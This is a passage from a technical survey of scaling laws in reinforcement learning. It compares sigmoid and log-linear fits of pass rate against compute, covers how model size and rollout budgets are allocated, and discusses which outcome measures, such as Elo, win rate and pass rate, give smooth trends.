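They then combined the winners into ScaleRL, restored one component at a time to its baseline setting, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the variants reached the same asymptote, within the margin of 0.02. Going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision barely changed the asymptote of the 8-billion-parameter model. The DAPO variant was mainly less efficient, with a B of 1.77 against 2.01 for the full recipe.

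The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore reflects how much the mismatch hurt one fragile recipe, not the general value of 32-bit precision. CISPO apparently prevents most of that harm by itself. Precision mattered again on Scout, where ScaleRL did better with the fix. Khatri and colleagues keep such components because one that looks redundant in one setting can prevent instability in another.

The early figures are also less reliable because their asymptotes were fitted to runs that broke down before levelling off. The baseline became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, and the version with the precision fix lasted to about 6,000. The 16,000-hour experiments are better evidence, and in those the details of the algorithm mostly affected how quickly the model improved.

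### Early leaders that fall behind

Increasing the batch size and the maximum answer length raised the ceiling of the full recipe. The standard recipe uses 768 answers per update and allows about 14,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the fitted constants for several of the larger runs.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8B | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 answers per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
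| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers raises the asymptote by 0.035 but more than quadruples the compute needed to reach the midpoint. For a model that starts at a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.60 for the standard batch and 0.53 for the large one at 16,000 GPU-hours. The curves cross at around 38,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the large batch leads by 0.64 to 0.61. A team that compared the two batch sizes at 16,000 GPU-hours, a large experiment by academic standards, would pick the wrong one for a long run. Longer answers also slow learning at first but give better results in the end.

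Fitting the curve lets a developer compare asymptotes instead of current scores, but this can prevent the mistake only if the short run is long enough to estimate the asymptote. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the large-batch run had barely passed its midpoint. The published forecast for it used data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, which is past the point where the curves cross in this example.

With the total number of answers in a batch held fixed, the number of answers per problem made little difference. The asymptotes for 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per problem were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. The team describes the curves as essentially unchanged, although the gap between 8 and 16 answers slightly exceeds their own margin of error. They suggest that clearer differences may appear with much larger batches.

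Some runs fall behind because they collapse. The formula cannot represent this, since its predicted pass rate never falls. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with recipes based on those of four other developers, and the one based on DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL reached a higher asymptote than all four, but the team had tuned it on this model and these problems.

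The ScaleRL paper traces most of the instability to answers that hit the length limit before finishing. At a batch size of 768, when 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off this way, performance typically declined and did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL forces the model to stop thinking at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and write its final answer. This kept unfinished answers below 5 percent for over 90 percent of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2 percent throughout training on Scout.

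Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable, scalable recipes. This makes the claim partly circular, because a developer often learns that a recipe is unstable only by running it until it fails. The share of unfinished answers is a useful warning sign, but the curve doesn't include it.

### Validation problems and outside tests

Khatri and colleagues drew their validation problems from the same collection as the training problems, following the practice in pretraining research. This helps explain why their curves are so regular. ScaleRL's score also rose steadily with compute on AIME 2024, an outside test.

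In runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the validation problems kept rising. A developer who watched only the validation curve would have kept training after the model had stopped getting better at other mathematics. Larger batches avoided this stagnation, so their advantage is greater than the gap between the fitted asymptotes (0.61 for smaller batches, 0.645 for larger ones).

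The runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per update had almost the same entropy at every step, but the larger batch did much better on outside tests throughout. Entropy measures how varied the model's next-token choices are, and some researchers use it to judge whether a policy is still exploring.

In a run on mathematics and code together, both pass rates followed S-curves, and the later points again stayed close to the forecasts. The mathematics curve had nearly the same constants as in the standard run. The code curve reached its midpoint earlier, at 1,675 GPU-hours, but its B was only 1.09, so it approached its ceiling much more slowly.

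Each fit holds for only one model and one set of problems. A developer could not have predicted from the 8-billion-parameter model's asymptote of 0.61 that Scout's would be 0.71, or that Scout would outperform the smaller model with a sixth of its compute. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that such studies concern quantities specific to one domain, such as the pass rate on a particular dataset. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that span model sizes and datasets to future work. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Tan et al., 2026) has since reported a power law fitted across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

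In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert argues that the curves are most useful for choosing between training recipes, and that we learn less from them about the nature of models than from pretraining laws. He also doubts that the training data are hard enough. In his experience, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most problems of this kind by imitating reasoning traces, and harder data may become the bottleneck once people start from stronger models. He considers it essential to reproduce the trends on other data.

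### A straight line fits too

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curve on a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They used GRPO to train one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The study does not replicate ScaleRL, since it used a different recipe and far less compute. It also measured progress on outside benchmarks instead of held-out training problems, and fitted the curve from the start of training without dropping the first pass.

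They compared the S-curve with a simpler formula that other groups have used:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the gain for each unit of log-compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line starts from R₀. The formula is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and has no ceiling. The S-curve is also almost straight near its midpoint. In the example with an asymptote of 0.60 and B = 1, the line tangent to the curve at 2,000 GPU-hours stays within 0.3 percentage points of it from 1,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The two formulas therefore cannot be told apart using data from the middle of a run, but their forecasts for longer runs differ. At 16,000 GPU-hours the line gives 0.61 and the curve gives 0.56, and at 100,000 the line gives 0.79 and the curve gives 0.59.

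Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the S-curve better predicted its average score and its results on mathematics and planning tests, while the line overshot more and more. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

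The fitted ceilings are the weakest part. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-curve twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the scores the models had already reached, all in percent. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 | Asymptote from GPU-hours | Asymptote from steps |
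|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics and code | MATH-500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

The step-based fit wrongly predicts that a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics will eventually solve every problem in LiveCodeBench. It puts the midpoint of that rise at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times further than the data extend. For the other model, changing only the unit of compute moves the predicted LiveCodeBench ceiling by ten points, and the step-based ceiling for AIME 2024 is below the score already observed.

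Khatri and colleagues' asymptotes are below 100 percent, more likely because their longest runs continued far past the midpoint than because their search stopped at 0.80. Most short runs end while the score is still climbing. The search limit ruled out an asymptote of 100 percent, but the reported values all lie well below 0.80, so the limit did not determine them.

Cheng and colleagues were also the first to derive either formula from the dynamics of training. In their model, a policy picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes strategies that lead to correct answers more likely. They assume a single training problem and a policy whose skill at carrying out strategies has stopped changing. Over a limited stretch of training, the pass rate then stays close to both an S-curve and a straight line, and the error shrinks as the square of the stretch's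 width. Since the result covers both formulas and holds only locally, it gives developers no reason to prefer either one for forecasting.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had the same difficulty because most of its runs ended before the pass rate levelled off, so it fits the straight line. The data were sufficient to determine the full S-curve only for its smallest models, which have 20 million parameters. Their asymptote was predictable from the loss at the end of pretraining. If that relation held for larger models, a developer could estimate the asymptote before starting reinforcement learning.

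## Model size and sampling budget in reinforcement learning for mathematics

Khatri and colleagues' curve leaves open how large a model to train and how many attempts to sample for each problem. Two later studies vary these choices. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted one law across them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, kept to models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts. (They are a different group from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who tested the S-curve on Qwen3-14B.)

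### A slope for each model size

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each size and running every configuration three times. They tested the models on 500 problems held out from the same collection. Their test loss, L, is the share of answers that are wrong, so a pass rate of 45 percent is a loss of 0.55. The law is

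log L = −k(N) log X + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters and X is either the compute, C, or the number of training problems, D. The slope k(N) is what they call learning efficiency. Measured against compute, it gives the compute efficiency of a model size, and measured against problems, its data or sampling efficiency. E(N) sets the height of the line.

The fitted compute slope for the 14-billion-parameter base model is k = 0.068, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.068, or 0.855. The model finished training with a pass rate of 45 percent. The law predicts 53 percent after ten times as much compute and 60 percent after a hundred times as much.

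Compute efficiency and data efficiency are nearly the same measurement. Compute is C = φND, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of problems, and φ is constant if the amount of text per problem is constant. Substituting this into the compute law gives the data law, with the same k and a different E. The fitted slopes for the 14-billion-parameter base model are close, at 0.068 for compute and 0.074 for data. Good fits to both compute and data are therefore not independent evidence for the law.

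Tan and colleagues fitted the slopes themselves with

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the highest slope any model could reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. If N₀ were 10 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach 41 percent of the maximum slope, a 14-billion one 58 percent, a 32-billion one 76 percent and a 72-billion one 88 percent. Tan and colleagues found that the gain from size diminishes beyond 32 billion parameters, for both compute and data. But the formula assumes a maximum slope, so fitting it will produce one whether or not the slopes really level off. The researchers say they couldn't check the trend above 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

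Larger models usually had a lower loss at equal compute, although they use more compute per token. The exception was among the largest models, where the 32-billion-parameter model at first had a lower loss than the 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model can train on 2.25 times as many tokens with the same compute.

### How well the lines fit

Tan and colleagues report an R² above 0.99. The losses run from about 0.93 for the smallest base model after training to about 0.41 for the largest model, and each size has its own E. An R² calculated over all sizes together could therefore be very high even if the lines described the progress within each run badly. The fits the team made for single models, when the study still stopped at 14 billion parameters, were much looser:

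| Parameters | Slope, base | R², base | Slope, instruction-tuned | R², instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 0.0055 | 0.31 |
| 1.5B | 0.0338 | 0.81 | 0.0063 | 0.29 |
| 3B | 0.0168 | 0.62 | 0.0153 | 0.57 |
| 7B | 0.0370 | 0.79 | 0.0436 | 0.81 |
| 14B | 0.0680 | 0.92 | 0.0454 | 0.82 |

Larger base models don't always have steeper slopes, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model has twice the slope of the 3-billion-parameter one. Among the instruction-tuned models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters barely raises the slope. The smallest models hardly learned, so their slopes mostly reflect noise.

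The shape of the law is also uncertain. Since the pass rate is 1 − L, the law is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, with the asymptote fixed at 100 percent. It implies that even the 0.5-billion-parameter model would eventually solve every problem. Like the S-curve, it is hard to tell from a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Between losses of 0.65 and 0.55, the curve and the line differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. Tan and colleagues also sorted the problems from easy to hard, so difficulty rises along with compute during a run, and a different order might give a different slope.

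### The forecast for 72 billion parameters

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula for the slope k(N) to the models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the slope for a 72-billion-parameter model, 2.25 times the size of the largest model in the fit. They report that the prediction closely matched the actual run. They also fitted the early steps of a single model's run and forecast the rest, with similar success.

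To forecast a larger model's loss, a developer would still have to measure where it starts, because the study has a formula for the slope but none for E(N). An error in the slope can also go unnoticed. Suppose the true slope is 0.09 and a developer reuses 0.08 from the next smaller model. If the loss starts at 0.50 and training uses ten times the compute, the two slopes give losses of 0.406 and 0.416. This difference of one percentage point is hard to detect with 500 test problems.

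They then applied the same procedure to four Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and again report an R² above 0.99. Because this fit used all four sizes, it describes a second model family but doesn't test a forecast. The same functional form fit both families, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50 percent and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen at about 59. Size is a poor guide to scores across model generations. Without any training by the team, Qwen3 models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 41.8, 36.6, 38.8 and 41.2 percent on the same 500 problems. The 4-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, which reached 38.0 percent after reinforcement learning.

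### Training on the same problems again

Verified mathematics problems are scarce, so Tan and colleagues tested the effect of training repeatedly on a small set. They fixed the total number of problems a 7-billion-parameter model trained on, counting repeats, and cut the number of different problems by a factor τ of up to 100. Each smaller set kept the same mix of difficulty, and the model trained on it from easy to hard on every pass.

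The final loss did not deteriorate significantly with up to 25 repeats of each problem (τ = 25), but the model clearly overfitted at 100 repeats (τ = 100). The runs took about 100 updates of 512 problems, or roughly 50,000 problems counting repeats, so 25 repeats correspond to about 2,000 different problems and 100 repeats to about 500.

Repetition is less harmful here than pretraining would suggest, because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem, and only the question and final answer repeat. But the result depends on the total amount of training. A developer who trains ten times longer on 2,000 problems would repeat each one 250 times, which the experiment doesn't cover.

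Cheng and colleagues found a limit at a similar number of problems when they trained on sets of 6,000 and 500 problems with different numbers of attempts per problem. Performance on the larger set improved up to 512 attempts. On the smaller set, it stopped improving at 256 attempts, and 512 led to overfitting and a lower score.

### Dividing a sampling budget

Their main question was how to spend a fixed number of attempts, C, which the literature calls rollouts. The budget divides into three factors:

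C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. B_p and n set how much work the GPUs do in parallel, while M sets how many times the model can learn from its results and then sample again. Cheng and colleagues count attempts rather than tokens because answer lengths aren't known in advance, but they found almost the same trend when they counted tokens.

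The experiments used about 120,000 H200 GPU hours, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two training sets were built according to how often that model succeeded before training. It was right in 30 to 60 percent of its attempts on the 6,000 easy problems and in at most one of 16 on the 5,000 hard ones. The experiments covered values of B_p from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, subject to a limit on the total number of attempts per update.

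For each number of attempts per problem, n, they plotted the pass rate on 300 held-out problems against the attempts used so far and fitted an S-curve. The highest curve at a given budget C gives the best n for that budget, written n*(C). With 32 problems per update, small values of n improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger values started slowly and kept improving for longer, so the best n rises with the budget. They fitted a second S-curve to log n* against log C. The best n is flat at small budgets, grows roughly as a power of the budget over a wide middle range, and then stops growing. On easy problems it stopped growing at 512, and raising n to 2,048 gave no further improvement.

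Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger batches. Changing the number of attempts per problem had little effect in their experiments, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts with the total batch size fixed, and most of Cheng and colleagues' gains came with many more attempts.

The number of problems per update, B_p, mattered less than n. On the easy set, the pass rate varied over a range of 9.2 percent as n changed and 1.9 percent as B_p changed. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing n from the fitted curve, taking the smallest B_p at which training stays stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

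The curve is based on noisy scores. The team kept only the points at which a run beat all its previous scores, counting improvements as small as half a percentage point. Scoring four answers to each of 300 problems gives a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, so some of these records were probably due to chance.

### An allocation worked through

Suppose a developer fits the curve on easy problems and finds that the best n is 64 for a budget C of 1 million attempts and 256 for 8 million. (These two values of n are invented, since the constants depend on the model and the problems.) With B_p = 32, the number of updates is C/(nB_p), rounded down. Cheng and colleagues also scale the learning rate with the square root of the attempts per update, starting from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 attempts.

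| Budget | n | Attempts per update | Updates | Learning rate | Passes through 6,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 64 | 2,048 | 488 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 |
| 8 million | 256 | 8,192 | 976 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 |
| 8 million | 64 | 2,048 | 3,906 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.8 |

With eight times the budget, the developer samples four times as many attempts per problem and makes twice as many updates. In the last row, the developer keeps the old n and trains longer instead. This gives four times as many updates as in the row above, but each update uses a quarter as many attempts, and the model goes through the same problems four times as often.

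The advice changes when hardware fixes the total batch, B_p × n, because more attempts per problem (n) then means fewer problems (B_p). On easy problems, short runs did better with many problems and few attempts at each, while long runs did better with fewer problems and more attempts at each. On hard problems, the best n rose and fell with the number of updates, and Cheng and colleagues found no simple rule.

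### Signal, noise and interference

The usual argument for a larger n is that it gives a cleaner gradient. Sampling more attempts at a problem doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it divides the variance around that average by n. If this were the whole story, a large n would be a bad investment. Cheng and colleagues consider a model that trains on one problem only and treats every possible answer as a separate option. After M updates, its distance from the best achievable performance is at most of the order of

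A/(nM) + B/M

where A reflects the noise in the gradient and B, which is much smaller, is the part that remains without noise. With one problem, the budget is C = nM, so the expression equals (A + Bn)/C. The noise term depends only on the total budget, and the other term gets worse as n rises. With A = 100 and B = 1, for example, 8 attempts per update give 108/C and 128 attempts give 228/C. The theory therefore favours few attempts and many updates, contrary to the experiments.

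Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between problems, in which an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. They compared training with 8 and 128 attempts per problem at the same compute. On the easy set, where the model initially solved every problem at least 30 percent of the time, training with 8 attempts produced a model that almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others any more. Progress was more even with 128 attempts. On hard problems, training with 128 attempts left fewer problems completely unsolved, while training with 8 made the model reliable on a subset.

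Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of more attempts came from a better estimate of the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. One run estimated the average from 256 attempts but updated the model on only 64 of them. It did about as well as a run that used 64 attempts for both, and worse than one that used 256 for both. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from broader exploration. But the experiment reduces only the noise in the average, and updating on 64 attempts still gives a noisier gradient than updating on all 256, so the result can't separate exploration from noise reduction in general.

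### Easy and hard problems

A problem gives GRPO no signal when every attempt fails. A model that is right 3 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and an 86 percent chance in 64. A model that is right 45 percent of the time has a more than 99 percent chance in 8 attempts.

The best n was lower on hard problems than on easier ones, and the largest values, such as 512, gave worse final results on the hard problems. Cheng and colleagues argue that with a large n, much of the budget goes to problems that stay unsolved, while a smaller n leaves more updates for problems the model already sometimes solves.

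The benefit of a larger n also depends on problem difficulty. On easy problems, it mainly raised the share that the model solved four times out of four. On hard ones, it raised the share solved at least once in four. With the same budget, a developer who wants reliable answers would therefore choose a different n from one who wants occasional solutions to difficult problems. On problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, 64 attempts were best for reliability, while with 256 the model found more solutions but had a lower average score.

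The results on hard problems are weaker evidence than those on easy problems. Varying n changed the pass rate by 3.1 percent and varying B_p changed it by 2.2 percent, both close to the sampling error. The training recipes also differed, because penalties on entropy and KL divergence stabilized training on easy problems but destabilized it on hard ones. The batch limit was lower for hard problems, at 16,384 attempts. With 1,024 problems per update, this allowed at most 16 attempts per problem, so the apparent plateau at large B_p may just result from the limit.

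Cheng and colleagues call a scaling law predictable if one can extrapolate it from smaller budgets to larger ones, but they report no test of their curve beyond the budgets they fitted. They instead tested the trend in other settings, and a larger n also gave better results at high compute for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with PPO and CISPO as well as GRPO, and on AIME 2024. The saturation point differed between models. On easy problems, the held-out scores of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving or fell at 128 attempts, a quarter of the 512 found for Qwen2.5-7B.

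### What a fixed split does to a fitted slope

On the study's website, Cheng and colleagues object that earlier work on scaling with model size ignored the other hyperparameters. Tan and colleagues tested the number of attempts separately and call it a practical lever tied to the compute budget, but their law has no term for it. They used the same learning rate and 512 problems per update for every model size, and compute grew within a run only as the run went on. Their k(N) therefore measures the gain from more updates rather than the gain from optimally allocated compute.

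The measured benefit of more compute can depend heavily on whether the number of attempts per problem is tuned at each budget. Suppose that when the budget grows tenfold, the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.57 with 8 attempts per problem and from 0.63 to 0.50 with 128. Choosing the better number of attempts at each budget lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.50, a log-log slope of 0.079, while using 8 attempts throughout gives a slope of only 0.022. A developer who tested only 8 attempts would conclude that ten times the compute is hardly worth buying, although the model and the problems are the same.

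A fixed split could also distort the comparison between sizes. Tan and colleagues' smallest base model ended with a pass rate of 7 percent and their largest with about 59, so the same problems were hard for one and fairly easy for the other. Cheng and colleagues found that the best n is higher on easy problems. If that holds here, a single value would hold back the largest models most, and a better split might remove some of the saturation beyond 32 billion parameters. Nobody has tested this. Cheng and colleagues varied problem difficulty rather than model size, and all their models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

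Tan and colleagues' set-up was probably reasonable for its own budget. Their runs lasted about 100 updates, and Cheng and colleagues recommend many problems per update for short runs. Extrapolating the trend to ten or a hundred times the compute is a problem because that way of dividing the compute would no longer be the right one.

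## Which outcome measures give smooth trends

Gao and colleagues fitted their law to a gold reward, Rafailov and colleagues to a win rate, Raychev and colleagues to Elo ratings, and Khatri, Tan and their colleagues to pass rates. The measure partly determines the shape of the curve, so the same improvement can look like a straight line, a flattening curve or a sudden jump.

As a simple example, suppose the gold rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and selects the one with the highest gold reward. A response passes a test if its gold reward exceeds 3. The win rate and Elo lead compare the selected response with a single response from the same policy.

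| Samples | Average gold reward | Win rate | Elo lead | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 90.9% | 400 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.0% | 800 | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 1,200 | 74.1% |

The gold reward gains less with each tenfold increase in n, and the win rate soon nears its maximum. The pass rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. Only Elo rises linearly with log n, and it would do so for any distribution of rewards. The n samples and the single response they are compared with come from the same policy, so the best of these n + 1 responses is among the n samples with probability n/(n + 1). The odds are therefore n to 1, which adds 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in n. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a benchmark for how efficiently language-model agents turn compute into better results.

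### Five measures compared

| Measure | Bounded? | Depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | No | the gold model | disagreement among people, and errors that the gold and proxy models share |
| Win rate | 0 to 100% | the judge and the opponent | how much better the winner is |
| Elo | Not by its formula | the judge and the set of opponents | the size of each win, and any absolute level of quality |
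| Pass rate | 0 to 100% | the problems, but no judge if a program checks the answers | faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
| Benchmark score | Usually | the tasks, and a judge for open-ended ones | opposite trends in the separate tasks |

For two players, Elo and the win rate carry the same information. A lead of D points means a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is 64 percent for 100 points and 76 percent for 200. Converting a win rate to Elo removes the ceiling but magnifies the noise near it. With 256 comparisons, as in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the standard error is about 22 Elo points when the true win rate is 50 percent and about 110 when it is 99 percent. Elo therefore works best with many opponents of similar strength. It also gives each player only one number. If policy A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, all three get the same rating.

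Elo can have a ceiling too. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained agents to play Hex and rated them against perfect play. An agent rated 50 points below a perfect player should win about 43 percent of games against that player, and it can gain only 50 more points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that below the ceiling, the ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every board size. Neumann and Gros found a similar trend for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They point out that a rating is 400 times the logarithm of a player's strength, so if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law in compute.

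### Elo for an agent that plays alone

Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo to single-player games. They trained agents to play Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. They used an actor-critic algorithm, in which the network both chooses actions and estimates future reward. Researchers usually measure performance in such games by mean episode return, the average total reward per playthrough.

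To rate the agents, the team had every trained agent play the same 1,024 held-out instances of each game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won it, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the pairwise win rates and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

This procedure compares returns only by which is higher. Suppose one agent scores 40 and 12 on two instances, and another scores 8 and 15. Each wins once, so they draw, even though their mean returns are 26 and 11.5. This keeps an uneven reward scale from distorting the ratings, but it also hides that the first agent collected more than twice as much reward.

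The team fitted Elo as a straight line in the logarithm of compute, using budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute would thus win about 80 and 78 percent of its comparisons. They then tested the line at 10 and 100 times the largest budget in the fit:

| Game | Compute beyond the fit | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error |
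|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

An error of 80 points means the predicted agent would beat the real one 61 percent of the time instead of 50. The agents at 100 times performed as well as the line predicts for agents with less than half their compute.

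Zheng and colleagues describe Elo as reliable for extrapolation up to two orders of magnitude. That is fair for Starpilot but overstates Elo's reliability for Craftax. The last tenfold increase in the Craftax budget added only 98 points to the best rating at the previous budget. Compared with the agent whose size the team had predicted at that previous budget, the gain was 123 points, little more than half of the gain expected from the trend line. The curve had apparently begun to flatten, and an extrapolation to 1,000 times the budget could be much less accurate.

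Mean episode return did worse. The team fitted it with the same kind of line, which matched the data well in Starpilot but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax the line did not match even the data it was fitted to, and the error at ten times the compute was huge. The team did not try a formula with a ceiling, which might have suited the return better.

### The best model size in Craftax

The same runs also gave a scaling law for model size, measured by the operations the network performs on each frame of the game. The best size grew with compute as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. At ten times the compute, the predicted size was 31 percent too large in Starpilot, which lowered the score by 8 Elo points. In Craftax it was only 3 percent off, but the agent scored 25 points below the peak of the fitted curve. Such a small error is unlikely to lose three times as many points as a large one,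 so differences of 25 points are probably noise.

In Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily at smaller compute budgets. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

They attribute this to the order in which the agent learns skills. On most levels the agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens, but on the first level the door is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than reaching that door, which is surrounded by stone, so the agent learns to fight first. When it discovers the dungeon behind the door, it stops fighting, because entering the dungeon earns more reward. It can then reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting, so a larger network has no advantage. A smaller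 network needs less compute per frame, so it can train on more frames with the same compute.

The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon changed as this explanation predicts, but the team did not test the explanation with another algorithm. Their law for model size starts at 10^15 operations, so the smooth trend covers only budgets above the reversal. They conclude that a single scaling law may not hold in every environment.

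### Intrinsic performance

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), an earlier OpenAI study, dealt with uneven rewards differently. In the game StarPilot, the agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. The return rises irregularly because reaching a mean of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

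"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" replaces the return with intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of compute with which any model in the same family reaches that return. Suppose a model family needs at least 3 units of compute to reach a return of 20. A badly sized model that used 5 units to reach 20 has an intrinsic performance of 3. For the best-sized models, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so its trend against compute is always a straight line.

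The study could then ask how performance depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of interactions with the game, E. The fit was

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance and the other symbols are constants. This resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining loss, and it also gives a best model size for each budget. The size grew with an exponent of 0.40 to 0.65 in three games including StarPilot, and about 0.76 in a version of the strategy game Dota 2.

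However, Hilton and colleagues say that intrinsic performance can't be used to extrapolate to returns no one has observed. To convert a forecast into a return, one has to know what return each amount of compute produces, and this is known only for amounts already tried. If the largest run used 3 units of compute, a forecast of 30 means only "as good as the best-sized model trained with 30 units", and that model's return is unknown.

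Elo has a milder form of this problem. Its straight line is a finding, because the ratings come from comparing returns and could have followed another shape. But a forecast of 2,267 points in Craftax does not reveal what the agent will achieve in the game. Zheng and colleagues had to run the agent to learn that it scored 54.0 percent on the benchmark, compared with 20.6 percent for the best earlier published result. (It had also trained on 135 billion frames, against 4 billion.)

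In some environments, Hilton and colleagues found a meaningful measure that changes smoothly. In CoinRun, where each episode either succeeds or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with exponents of 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. On the easy setting, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would reach about 96 percent with ten times the compute and 98 percent with a hundred times.

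A pass rate in mathematics is also a share of successes, and Khatri and colleagues' S-curve contains the same idea. One can rearrange it as

(A − R) / (R − R₀) = (C_mid/C)^B

If the model starts at zero and the asymptote is 100 percent, the left side is the ratio of failures to successes, and that ratio follows a power law when performance follows the S-curve. If the asymptote is lower, a developer has to estimate it before the ratio plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

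Hilton and colleagues had a similar difficulty with ratings in Dota 2. They used TrueSkill, a system much like Elo, and the fit broke down at high ratings. They suspect that their family of models had a maximum attainable rating.

### How a measure can create a jump

Suppose a solution has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the steps succeed independently with the same probability. The pass rate is that probability to the tenth power:

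| Accuracy per step | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

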